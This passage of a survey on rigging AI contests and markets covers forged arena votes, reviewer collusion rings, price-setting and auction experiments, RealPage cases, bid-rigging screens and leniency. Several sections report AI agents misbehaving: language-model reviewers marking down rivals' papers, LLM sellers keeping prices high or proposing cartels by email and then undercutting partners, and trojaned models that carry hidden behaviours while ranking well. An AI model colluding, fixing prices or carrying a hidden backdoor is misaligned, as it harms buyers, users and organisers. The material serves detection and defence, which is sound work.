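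The countermeasure gives less weight to wins by models that rank lower in head-to-head results. It reduced the largest rise caused by copies from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Attacks that use chosen prompts are harder to counter because the voter can judge every answer honestly. Grouping prompts by language would stop an attacker who uses only Hungarian prompts, but choosing prompts from broad categories, such as creative or mathematical ones, also worked.

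The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. In the study, some models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, which was 2% of the total. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. The specialist leaderboards are much easier to manipulate, whether with votes or with clones.

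Instead of trying to catch every false vote, a platform could publish how many it would take to make a claim wrong. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, treat the votes between two models as a series of bets, at fair odds, that A will beat B. If A is no better than B, a bettor who starts with 1 is unlikely ever to become rich. Each forged vote can multiply the winnings only by a limited factor, so large winnings would take many forged votes to explain. In the simplest version the claim that A is better withstands

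ln(α · K) / c

forged votes, rounded down. K is the bettor's winnings, α is the accepted chance of a false claim and c is the most that one forged vote can add to ln K. If a win multiplies the winnings by 1.05, α is 5% and the bettor has reached one million, the claim withstands 221 forged votes.

On 1.8 million Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo found that the order of clearly separated models withstands about 2,000 forged votes. When they tested all pairs at once, they couldn't certify GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with no forgeries. They also couldn't certify which of the top two models was better on any of five benchmarks for leading models, so the order at the top can be uncertain even if nobody cheats. The method can also account for a company that tests many private variants and publishes only the best. This selection reduces the certified evidence by an amount that grows only with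 the logarithm of the number of variants, so an arena that knows the number could adjust for it instead of banning private variants. The adjustment would be too small if the company tested some variants under another name.

### Entrants who score one another

An organiser with too few judges may ask the entrants to score one another, as large AI conferences do when they require authors to review papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conferences, with acceptance rates and reviewer disagreement set to match real ones. Four reviewers score each paper, and the 27% with the highest average scores are accepted. Members of a collusion ring give one another's papers the top score.

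With random assignment, a ring's success depends on how likely a paper is to meet a friendly reviewer. If a paper has R reviewers and its author has m allies among the A − 1 other people in the pool, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

E = R · m / (A − 1)

If each paper is randomly assigned four reviewers from a pool of 10,000, a paper from a ring of 20 has at most a 4 × 19 / 9,999 chance, or about 0.76%, of being reviewed by another ring member. That reviewer's top score changes the decision for about three in ten of the papers that receive it, so collusion changes the decision for only 0.243% of the ring's papers.

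Large conferences usually let reviewers bid for the papers they want, which removes this protection. If the organiser grants each ally's bid with probability π, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at least

1 − (1 − π)^m

however large the pool is. With 19 allies and π at 10%, this is already 86.5%. At 30%, nearly six bids succeed on average for only four places, so allies often fill the whole panel. The ring then wins 71.0% of its papers through collusion, almost 300 times as many as under random assignment.

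The organiser would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids to keep the chance of a friendly reviewer below 10% for a ring of 20, or fewer than 2.6% for a ring of five. The organiser doesn't know who the allies are, so it has to limit every bidder, and some papers will lose their most knowledgeable reviewers. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

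Randomly assigning scoring accounts to panels protects an open AI contest only if accounts are hard to create. An owner who controls 1,000 of 10,000 scoring accounts would have at least one on about 34% of four-member panels. Having more entrants helps protect the contest only when most of the new accounts belong to other people.

Li and colleagues also replaced the simulated reviewers with language models, in groups of 50 that each contained two rings of five. Reviewers could mark down papers from outside their ring, which competed with their own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so at 75% of opportunities when it belonged to a ring and 12% when it didn't. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%.

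Part of the difference came from instructions to help the whole ring. When the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, DeepSeek's ring members still marked down outsiders 39% of the time and Qwen's 26%, while a conventional program with the same goal showed no such effect. The researchers assigned these agents to their rings. In separate runs, DeepSeek agents could choose their allies. They accepted about a fifth of the proposals they received and usually gave their allies' papers the top score.

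## Laboratory experiments on AI agents that price and bid

The agents in those simulated conferences either belonged to a ring from the start or could choose allies. Organisers also need to know whether entries from different owners will collude when nobody suggests it. Economists have studied this mainly by having AI agents set prices for simulated shops. The results apply most directly to auctions and markets among agents, and hardly at all to contests scored against an answer key.

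### Learning agents that set prices

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that each sell one product and pay 1 to make each unit. Both set their prices at the same time, round after round. If the prices are p_1 and p_2, firm 1 sells

q_1 = e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

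A firm that undercuts its rival therefore takes some of the rival's customers. The 1 at the end stands for people who buy from neither firm. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The agents use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last round and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of what that choice is worth, including later profits. After every round the agent corrects the cell it has just used:

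new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + δ · best value in the next row)

Here α is the speed of learning, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on the future, 0.95. If a cell holds 5.00, the agent earns 0.30, and the highest value in the next row is 5.20, then the cell rises to about 5.04. The agents begin by choosing prices at random and do so less and less often. They can't send messages, and the program contains no reference to collusion.

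Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This measure is 0% under competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. It averaged 85% over 1,000 runs, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might not have learned that undercutting would be profitable. The researchers let each pair settle on prices, forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, and observed the other's response. When the settled price was 1.78, the other agent dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. This punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the cheating agent 3% to 4% of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, the cheating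 agent lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high. That is hard to explain unless it had learned that a price war would follow. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and their profit gains were small.

### Objections to the pricing result

At mid-range settings, the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their agents in simulation first. They tested this by giving trained agents new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. In another test, an extra firm entered and left the market at random, and the gain fell below 60%. Both results are mildly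 reassuring for open competitions, where opponents change often.

Other economists doubt that the agents are colluding. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, both Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that agents can reach seemingly collusive prices because they explored other prices too little. Asker and colleagues found that prices also depend on whether an agent learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

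Calvano and colleagues partly answer the objection that too little exploration caused the high prices. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and the profit gain stayed between 70% and 90%. It tended to be highest when the agents explored a lot, the opposite of what one would expect if the objection were right. The objection about unused prices is harder to answer, because the agents in all 10,000 combinations corrected one cell at a time. The experiment shows that simple programs can learn to collude and to punish cheating, but not how likely this is with the programs firms would choose.

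### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need years of practice in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was also a machine.

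The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder and were substantially higher with the other wording, sometimes above the monopoly price. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with either wording already agreed, 20 times out of 20, that a lower price sells more.

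Agents whose prompt wording led to higher prices also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, and let it choose its price again. The warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, and a note recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, but they show that the notes influence the price.

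The results also suggest that owners can't easily prevent high prices by rewording the instructions. When the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits, which in theory should make them collude less, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the higher-priced version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and their reported profits work out to a profit gain of about 43%. This is well below GPT-4's near-monopoly profits under the same wording, but far above the competitive level.

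### Sellers that differ from one another

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are a poor substitute for entries from different owners. When Fish and colleagues gave each AI seller differently worded instructions, prices stayed above the competitive level, and the seller whose instructions included a reminder about undercutting earned more than its rival.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested more kinds of difference between agents, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent ignored future rounds, and to 7% when only one had access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. The result on past prices supports the earlier argument that an organiser can weaken collusion by publishing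 less.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fades as the number of sellers grows. They found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they measured all three percentages against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand, Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers at 1.33, and the same calculation gives about 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the four sellers priced about 23% above the competitive level, and even the lowest-priced of the five was about 15% above it. Adding sellers therefore helped buyers less than the published percentages suggest.

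Lee ran the most direct test of entries from different owners. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using models from up to four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All were cheap models with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, so stronger models might behave differently. Each combination had 20 runs. Lee's results include these:

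| The four sellers | Average profit gain | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 17 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 16 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 5 |
| All GPT | −15% | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 19 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 5 |
| One of each | 2% | 3 |

The figure for GPT is negative because high prices drove away so many customers that the agents' profits fell. The agents charged 2.62 on average, far above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers.

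The table shows that agents from different developers can keep prices high without communicating. The mixture of Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain of all. Sellers did much worse in the market with one model from each developer, but half the runs there still ended in at least partial collusion. Over all combinations, mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a gap that could easily be chance. No individual effect of mixing was statistically significant either, after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

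Some of this is probably not collusion in the strict sense. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and after round 30 they rarely changed their prices. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. In four runs, all the Gemini agents stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. This looks more like inertia than the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. Buyers overpay in both cases, but inert sellers are easier to beat. By Lee's figures, a seller that drops to 1.50 while its three rivals hold the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34. An owner who builds an agent to win would probably discover this.

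Two other experiments found that mixing models offers little protection against collusion. Lee describes one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where the buyers were also AI agents. Mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collude than groups using a single model.

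Agents built on the same public model may still pose an extra risk, because their owners may end up coordinating bids without ever meeting. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), 20 models from 19 developers bid in a first-price auction, each under three prompts. Bids from the same model tended to move together even after the researchers allowed for differences between the items on sale, while bids from different models did not. More randomness in the models' answers weakened this correlation. Bids that move together aren't necessarily low, so this doesn't contradict Lee.

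### Shopkeepers that can email one another

Vending-Bench, created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic version, in which each model plays alone and its score is its average final balance over five runs. In the Arena version, according to Futurism, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another and so make explicit agreements.

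AI agents have repeatedly colluded on prices in experiments. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an early 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals. The price of water rose to $3, and the model then wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers five later Arena runs, in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It described one plan as "technically collusion, which is risky" and went ahead with it. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted price-fixing proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

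Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test, reported in the summer of 2026, that involved Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models emailed under pseudonyms, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price. According to TechCrunch's account of the deal, quoted by Reece (2026), the models paid $1.50 for each bottle and agreed to sell for at least $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, which gave it a chance to take its partners' customers by giving up one cent a bottle. Members of a bidding ring in a first-price auction can break their agreement in a similar way, by bidding slightly more than the ring's chosen winner.

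A model's developer seems to be a poor predictor of whether the model will collude. In the Fable 5 runs, the Claude models colluded and the GPT model did not, which is the reverse of the result in the secret-channel experiment described earlier.

The Arena runs are too few to show how often models collude, but they do show that some models will propose a cartel on their own initiative if they can talk to rivals. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them bolder. An organiser can look for such agreements in the agents' emails, though models might in principle hide signals in innocent-looking text.

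### Learning agents in auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Unlike the agents of Calvano and colleagues, these agents didn't condition their choices on past rounds, so they couldn't learn to punish a particular move. Each of the 1,000 experiments ran for a million auctions. In second-price auctions both agents ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive outcome. In first-price auctions the seller received only 0.24 on average.

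The difference comes from what happens after an agent tries a new bid. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and each wins half the time. One tries 0.35, wins every time and keeps bidding that amount. The other now always loses at 0.30, so it lowers its estimate of that bid's value and tries others. If it also settles on 0.35, each agent again wins half the time but pays more than before, so both tend to lower their bids again. A winner whose bid is far above its rival's also learns to lower it. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so the winner gains nothing by lowering a high bid. Even when Banchio and Skrzypacz started the agents at low bids, the second-price agents returned to the competitive level.

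The low bids disappeared when the agents were told after each first-price auction what bid would have won and used this to update their estimates for every possible bid. The agent that lost with 0.30 could then learn that 0.30 no longer earned anything against a rival bidding 0.35. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise notes that the low revenue arises with specific implementations of identical Q-learning agents.

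The remedy may not work with language models. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 bidders the same information in a first-price auction and again tried two wordings. When reminded that higher bids win more often, agents bid close to the item's full value. When reminded that lower bids bring higher profits, they each earned 11.5% of the item's value, which left the seller about 77%. The experiment had only 12 runs per wording and no second-price auction for comparison.

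These findings address a different question from ring theory, which finds second-price auctions easier to rig, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Ring theory is about whether bidders will keep an agreement they have already made, while Banchio and Skrzypacz studied agents that learned by trial and error with no agreement. Their agents were unlikely to discover a ring's usual arrangement, in which one member bids high and the others stay out, because the others need a payment or a later turn in return. The agents couldn't pay each other or keep track of turns, and one that kept losing would try higher bids.

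The better format therefore depends on the entrants. If they are simple learning programs that can't communicate, a second-price auction is safer. If their owners can make deals, or the agents can email one another, a first-price auction at least tempts the partners to cheat on each other. Publishing the lowest winning bid can stop simple learners from drifting to low bids, but it also helps members of a ring check on one another.

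### When owners choose the agents

Most of these experiments involve two to five agents in markets with fixed costs and steady demand. Some collusion persists under more realistic conditions. For example, when Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the profit gain fell only from 85% to 80%. But none of these experiments resembles a contest with hundreds of changing entrants.

A more serious limit is that the researchers chose the agents, whereas in an open competition owners choose them and will tend to keep whichever earns the most. Lee's results suggest that this could reduce collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude, which earned less than DeepSeek. Owners who chose by profit would switch to DeepSeek, and a market of four DeepSeek agents had a profit gain of only 24%.

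Owners could also learn to choose agents that punish undercutting, which would make collusion more stable. An owner who secretly controlled two of the sellers could tell them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues suggested studying firms that choose their agents' settings strategically, but these experiments don't let owners do that. Evidence on firms that pick their own pricing software has to come from real markets, such as those for petrol and rented housing.

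## Market evidence from cartels and shared pricing software

German petrol stations offer the best evidence on firms that choose their own pricing software. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study the arrival of pricing software in 2017. They found that the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, only if the station had local competitors.

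### Petrol stations that changed their habits

Stations don't disclose what software they use, so the researchers had to infer it. In an earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week of the sharpest change, and they counted the station as an adopter if two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, report that the accepted version dropped the size of price changes and added reactions to oil prices and local weather. By that test, about 20% of stations were adopters.

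Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters often helps stations pay for new technology, and its decisions shouldn't depend on who manages a particular station.

The estimates changed between versions, beginning with Assad's first draft of 2020:

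| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted version, 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% |

The last column covers two-station markets in the drafts and markets with two or three stations in the accepted version. In the 2021 draft, a 38% rise was 3.2 cents a litre. Margins didn't change where only one of two stations adopted the software, or at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

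Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. By then, each station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment for price cuts that Calvano and colleagues saw in simulation, but a station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes a year, far too few for its software to learn this behavior in the same way. Commercial software has a head start because, as Clark and Ershov explain, it trains on past data before it sets prices.

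### How much the missing dates matter

The study's main weakness is that it infers adoption from the same price records it uses to measure the effects, so any change in how a station sets prices could look like new software. For example, if a brand adopted a new pricing policy in 2017, habits and margins might change at all its stations, and a prediction based on the brand's other stations would not remove the error.

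The researchers' best reply is the pattern across markets. A new brand policy should usually affect stations without competitors too, and there is no obvious reason margins would rise only after both stations in a two-station town had changed. They also predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which cloud software needs, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. Random mistakes about who adopted would tend to make the estimated effect too small. The one-year delay is less certain because any error in an adoption date changes it directly. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the 2020 draft's evidence "weak positive".

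It seems likely that competition weakened where every station changed its pricing habits. It is less clear whether separate programs learned to cooperate, because the researchers couldn't see which stations used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) says that many German stations adopted software from one firm, a2i Systems. A shared supplier can weaken competition in a different way from programs that learn about each other. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software firm or petrol brand.

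### One supplier for many landlords

Suppose two landlords each own 100 flats and charge $1,000 a month. If one raises its rent to $1,100, it fills only 85 flats and its income drops from $100,000 to $93,500. If both raise their rents, each fills 95 flats and earns $104,500. Neither would raise its rent alone, but a pricing software supplier that advises both can recommend the increase to them on the same day, so the landlords never have to speak to each other. Neither then gains by returning to the old rent, because even 100 full flats would bring in only $100,000.

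Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. It works better if the supplier also collects its clients' private data, since it can then see what rivals' tenants actually pay and whether a higher rent is holding.

The US government made this kind of accusation against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the government alleged the software relied on nonpublic data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. The government also alleged that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. Sharing information at those meetings would be ordinary collusion, so the case wasn't only about competitors who never talk to each other.

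RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. ProPublica reported that RealPage agreed to stop using landlords' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents and to stop collecting it through market surveys. According to the Department of Justice, the company also accepted a monitor and agreed to help the government's case against landlords. Rico (2025) notes that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing".

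The case against the landlords continued into 2026. A final judgment against Greystar, a large property manager, was filed in March (Department of Justice, 2026). Willow Bridge settled in July, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports.

Renters had brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the settlements, which total $359,925,000 according to Angeion Group's official settlement site. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right.

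Other litigation continues. In May 2026, a federal judge ruled that RealPage and most of the landlords sued by New Jersey must face the state's antitrust claims. Koenig (2026) explains that the complaint accuses all but one of these landlords of largely handing their pricing decisions to RealPage. The settlements show that the accusation was serious enough for defendants to pay, but they don't measure how much the software raised rents.

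### State laws on shared algorithms

Four states have passed laws on shared pricing algorithms since October 2025:

| State | What the law restricts | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | landlords who set rents on an algorithm's recommendation | 15 December 2025 |
| California | shared pricing algorithms in any industry, if they form part of a conspiracy or someone coerces others to adopt the price | 1 January 2026 |
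| Connecticut | software that advises landlords using competitors' nonpublic data | 1 January 2026 |
| New Jersey | coordination of rents, including through algorithms and sensitive data | 1 July 2027 |

Foley & Lardner (2025) describe New York's law as the first state ban on setting rents by algorithm. The law applies to landlords who act knowingly or recklessly. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the ban violates its right to free speech, and in March 2026 the state again asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

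Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the other three laws. Connecticut still allows reports that combine existing rents without recommending future ones. Connecticut's maximum penalties are $100,000 for an individual and $1 million for a corporation (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

California's law matters most for AI competitions because it isn't limited to housing. It covers technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Two companies that rent the same bidding agent for an auction could fall under it if they conspire. The law has little bearing on leaderboards because they don't set prices.

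A shared supplier can also defeat an organiser's safeguards. If several owners send their bids or answers through one supplier before the deadline, that supplier can read them all, even if the organiser seals them on receipt. Checking identities or monitoring messages between owners would not reveal this, because the owners are different and do not contact each other. The RealPage settlement suggests a sensible remedy, which is to let entrants share a supplier but forbid the supplier to use one client's unpublished entry when advising another. Entrants would have to disclose their suppliers, and the organiser would need a way to check how the suppliers use the data.

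### Finding a ring in its bids

Economists also look for evidence of bidding rings in the bids. Many public contracts go to the lowest bidder. Once a ring has chosen its winner, other members often submit higher "cover bids" to make the auction look competitive, and these bids can reveal the ring.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied bids for New York State highway contracts on Long Island between 1979 and 1985. A federal court had convicted one firm of rigging bids, and prosecutors had named four others as co-conspirators, so Porter and Zona could compare suspected ring members with their competitors.

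Their test asks whether a firm's costs predict its losing bids as well as its winning ones. Let z_i stand for things that affect firm i's costs, such as how much of its capacity is already in use. The chance that it bids lowest is

e^(β·z_i) / Σ_j e^(β·z_j)

where β measures how strongly the cost factors matter. Remove the lowest bidder, and the same formula with the same β should predict who comes next. Porter and Zona estimated β once from the lowest bids and again from the order of the others. The two estimates agreed for the competitive firms but differed for the suspected ring. Costs helped predict which ring member bid lowest, but not the order of the ring's higher bids.

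A ring could pass this test by having every member work out an honest bid and add 20%. The bids would then rank in order of cost, as they do under competition. But the members would have to tell one another their true costs, which raises the problem that Graham and Marshall's banker was meant to solve. To use the test, an organiser also needs good measures of cost and some idea of whom to suspect.

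*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for noncompetitive bidding. Its main data covered about 90,000 public works contracts that Japan's national government awarded between 2001 and 2006. Very few losing bids came close to the winning bid, which is odd because a winner with no close rival could have asked for slightly more and still won.

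Suppose a firm's cost is c and a bid of b wins with probability D(b). If the firm bids as well as it can, raising its bid by a fraction ρ can't be profitable:

(b − c) · D(b) ≥ ((1 + ρ)b − c) · D((1 + ρ)b)

If a firm with a cost of $90 bids $100, raising its bid by 1% would increase its profit from $10 to $11. Bidding $100 makes sense only if the increase would lose the firm at least one in 11 of its wins. If almost no losing bids are within 1% of the winning ones, the increase would lose it almost no wins. Even a firm with no costs should lose at least about 1% of its wins by bidding 1% more, so extreme gaps between winning and losing bids are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about one another.

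The ring can close this gap by placing a cover bid just above the winner's, but that leaves other traces. Suppose a firm wins a quarter of its contracts, and cutting its bids by 1% would raise that to half. The cut would fail to increase its profits only if its costs were at least 98% of its bids, leaving a profit of at most about 2%. An organiser who knows that the usual profit is 15% would still have grounds for suspicion.

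The same four economists studied this kind of adaptation in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*. They proved that tests that competitive firms almost always pass, whatever their circumstances, create no new opportunities to collude, even if cartels adapt to them. An organiser can therefore publish such a test without making collusion worse. Looser rules, such as flagging all similar bids, don't have this guarantee and can punish honest entrants.

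### Tests for an AI competition

An organiser that runs many first-price auctions among AI agents could use the missing-bids test almost unchanged, because the organiser already has every bid. The test doesn't prove an agreement, because it would also flag simple learning agents that had drifted to low bids by themselves. The test doesn't work in a second-price auction, where winners don't pay their own bids.

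The organiser can also run the agents before the competition, which is rarely possible in ordinary markets. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish price cuts. An organiser could enter a dummy seller that cuts its price for one round and watch how the others respond. A ring that knows about the test could train its agents to recognise the dummy, so the organiser should vary the test and hide it among normal rounds.

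Scores are harder to use than bids because owners don't choose their scores the way bidders choose prices. A large gap between first and second place may just mean that one model is much better. An organiser could adapt Porter and Zona's test by checking whether past results and computing power predict the order of the lower entries. Dummy accounts might fit the predicted order badly, but so would beginners and people trying unusual methods.

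Submission times may reveal one person working through several accounts. Suppose two accounts each submit once a day for 30 days, at random times within the same 16 hours. On average, their submissions would fall within ten minutes of each other less than once in the month. The chance of six or more such matches is about 3 in 100,000 for any one pair, but a contest with 1,000 accounts has almost half a million pairs, so about 15 pairs would match that often by chance. Participants also tend to work in the evening, which produces more innocent matches.

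A ring can defeat this test by adding random delays, which takes almost no effort. Many probing accounts are harder to hide if the organiser combines submission times with scores and account ages, as participants in Zindi's solar contest did informally. These tests are worth running because they are easy to run, but a match should lead only to a request for code or an explanation, since submission times alone don't justify disqualification.

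### Paying a member to confess

A confession can provide proof that a statistical test can't. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess escapes some or all of its punishment. Suppose a ring member expects to gain $10,000 by continuing but faces a $50,000 fine if caught, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the ring unaided. If no partner will confess, continuing is worth $5,000 on average. If the first to confess pays no fine, confessing becomes the better choice once the member thinks a partner is more than about 9% likely to confess first.

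The United States introduced leniency in 1978 but attracted few confessions until 1993, when it made immunity automatic for a firm that confessed first, before any investigation. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase doesn't prove that the policy reduced collusion, since nobody can count hidden cartels.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to work around this problem using 20 years of US cases. If leniency works, discoveries should first jump as existing cartels confess, then fall below their old level as fewer new ones form. US discoveries followed this pattern. Miller estimated that leniency reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. These figures depend heavily on Miller's model, but the rise and fall are hard to explain if leniency did nothing. Brenner (2009) found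 weaker results for the European Union's 1996 programme, which seemed to shorten investigations but didn't clearly deter new cartels.

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) ran a laboratory experiment with human participants, which let them observe every cartel. Leniency deterred cartels, but those that still formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when people who reported a cartel also received a reward.

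An AI competition could copy this by letting the first ring member to confess keep its stake and paying it a bounty. If accounts are cheap, however, an owner could invent a ring among their own accounts and report it for the bounty. With stakes of $1,000 and a bounty of $1,500, an owner who reports one of their own accounts loses that account's stake but still makes $500. The organiser can prevent this by capping the bounty at the amount it collects from the accused accounts.

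Leniency can't expose a sybil owner who works alone, because there is no partner to confess. It helps more when identity checks force the owner to hire strangers. Each stranger can then collect the bounty by reporting the owner, so the owner has to pay all of them enough to stay silent.

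## Experiments that put trojaned models into competitions

Someone who enters a trojaned model can work alone, so the organiser can't expose them by paying partners to confess. The organiser has to judge the model by its behaviour, and the builder will have trained it to do well on any test the organiser is likely to run. Researchers have built such models to find out whether they can still rank well in a competition.

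### Climbing a leaderboard with a hidden behaviour

Suri and colleagues, who surveyed the 24 leaderboards described earlier, also developed TrojanClimb, a method for adding a hidden behaviour to a model while protecting its rank. They tried it on text embedding (used in search), text generation, text-to-speech and text-to-image models. They scored each model on their own machines and worked out where it would have ranked, rather than submitting it, to avoid exposing users to malicious models.

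| Leaderboard | Hidden behaviour | Success before | Success after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB (embedding) | prefers negative documents when a query mentions Amazon | 18.2% | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| MTEB (embedding) | prefers documents that contain a chosen web link | 18.5% | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |
| OpenCompass (text) | adds a link to a fake shopping site when summarising product reviews | 0% | 89.9% | 59 | 27 |
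| OpenCompass (text) | gives children's poems a US setting | 0% | 83.0% | 59 | 39 |
| TTSDS2 (speech) | reads sentences that mention Amazon in a sleepy voice | 16.9% | 98.7% | 15 | 20 |
| The researchers' own list of 12 image models | adds a Nike logo when the prompt mentions a boy | 0.9% | 96.9% | 6 | 4 |

The hidden behaviour worked well in all six cases, but no model reached first place. An appendix reports that one embedding model climbed from 23rd to 3rd, which doesn't match the main results.

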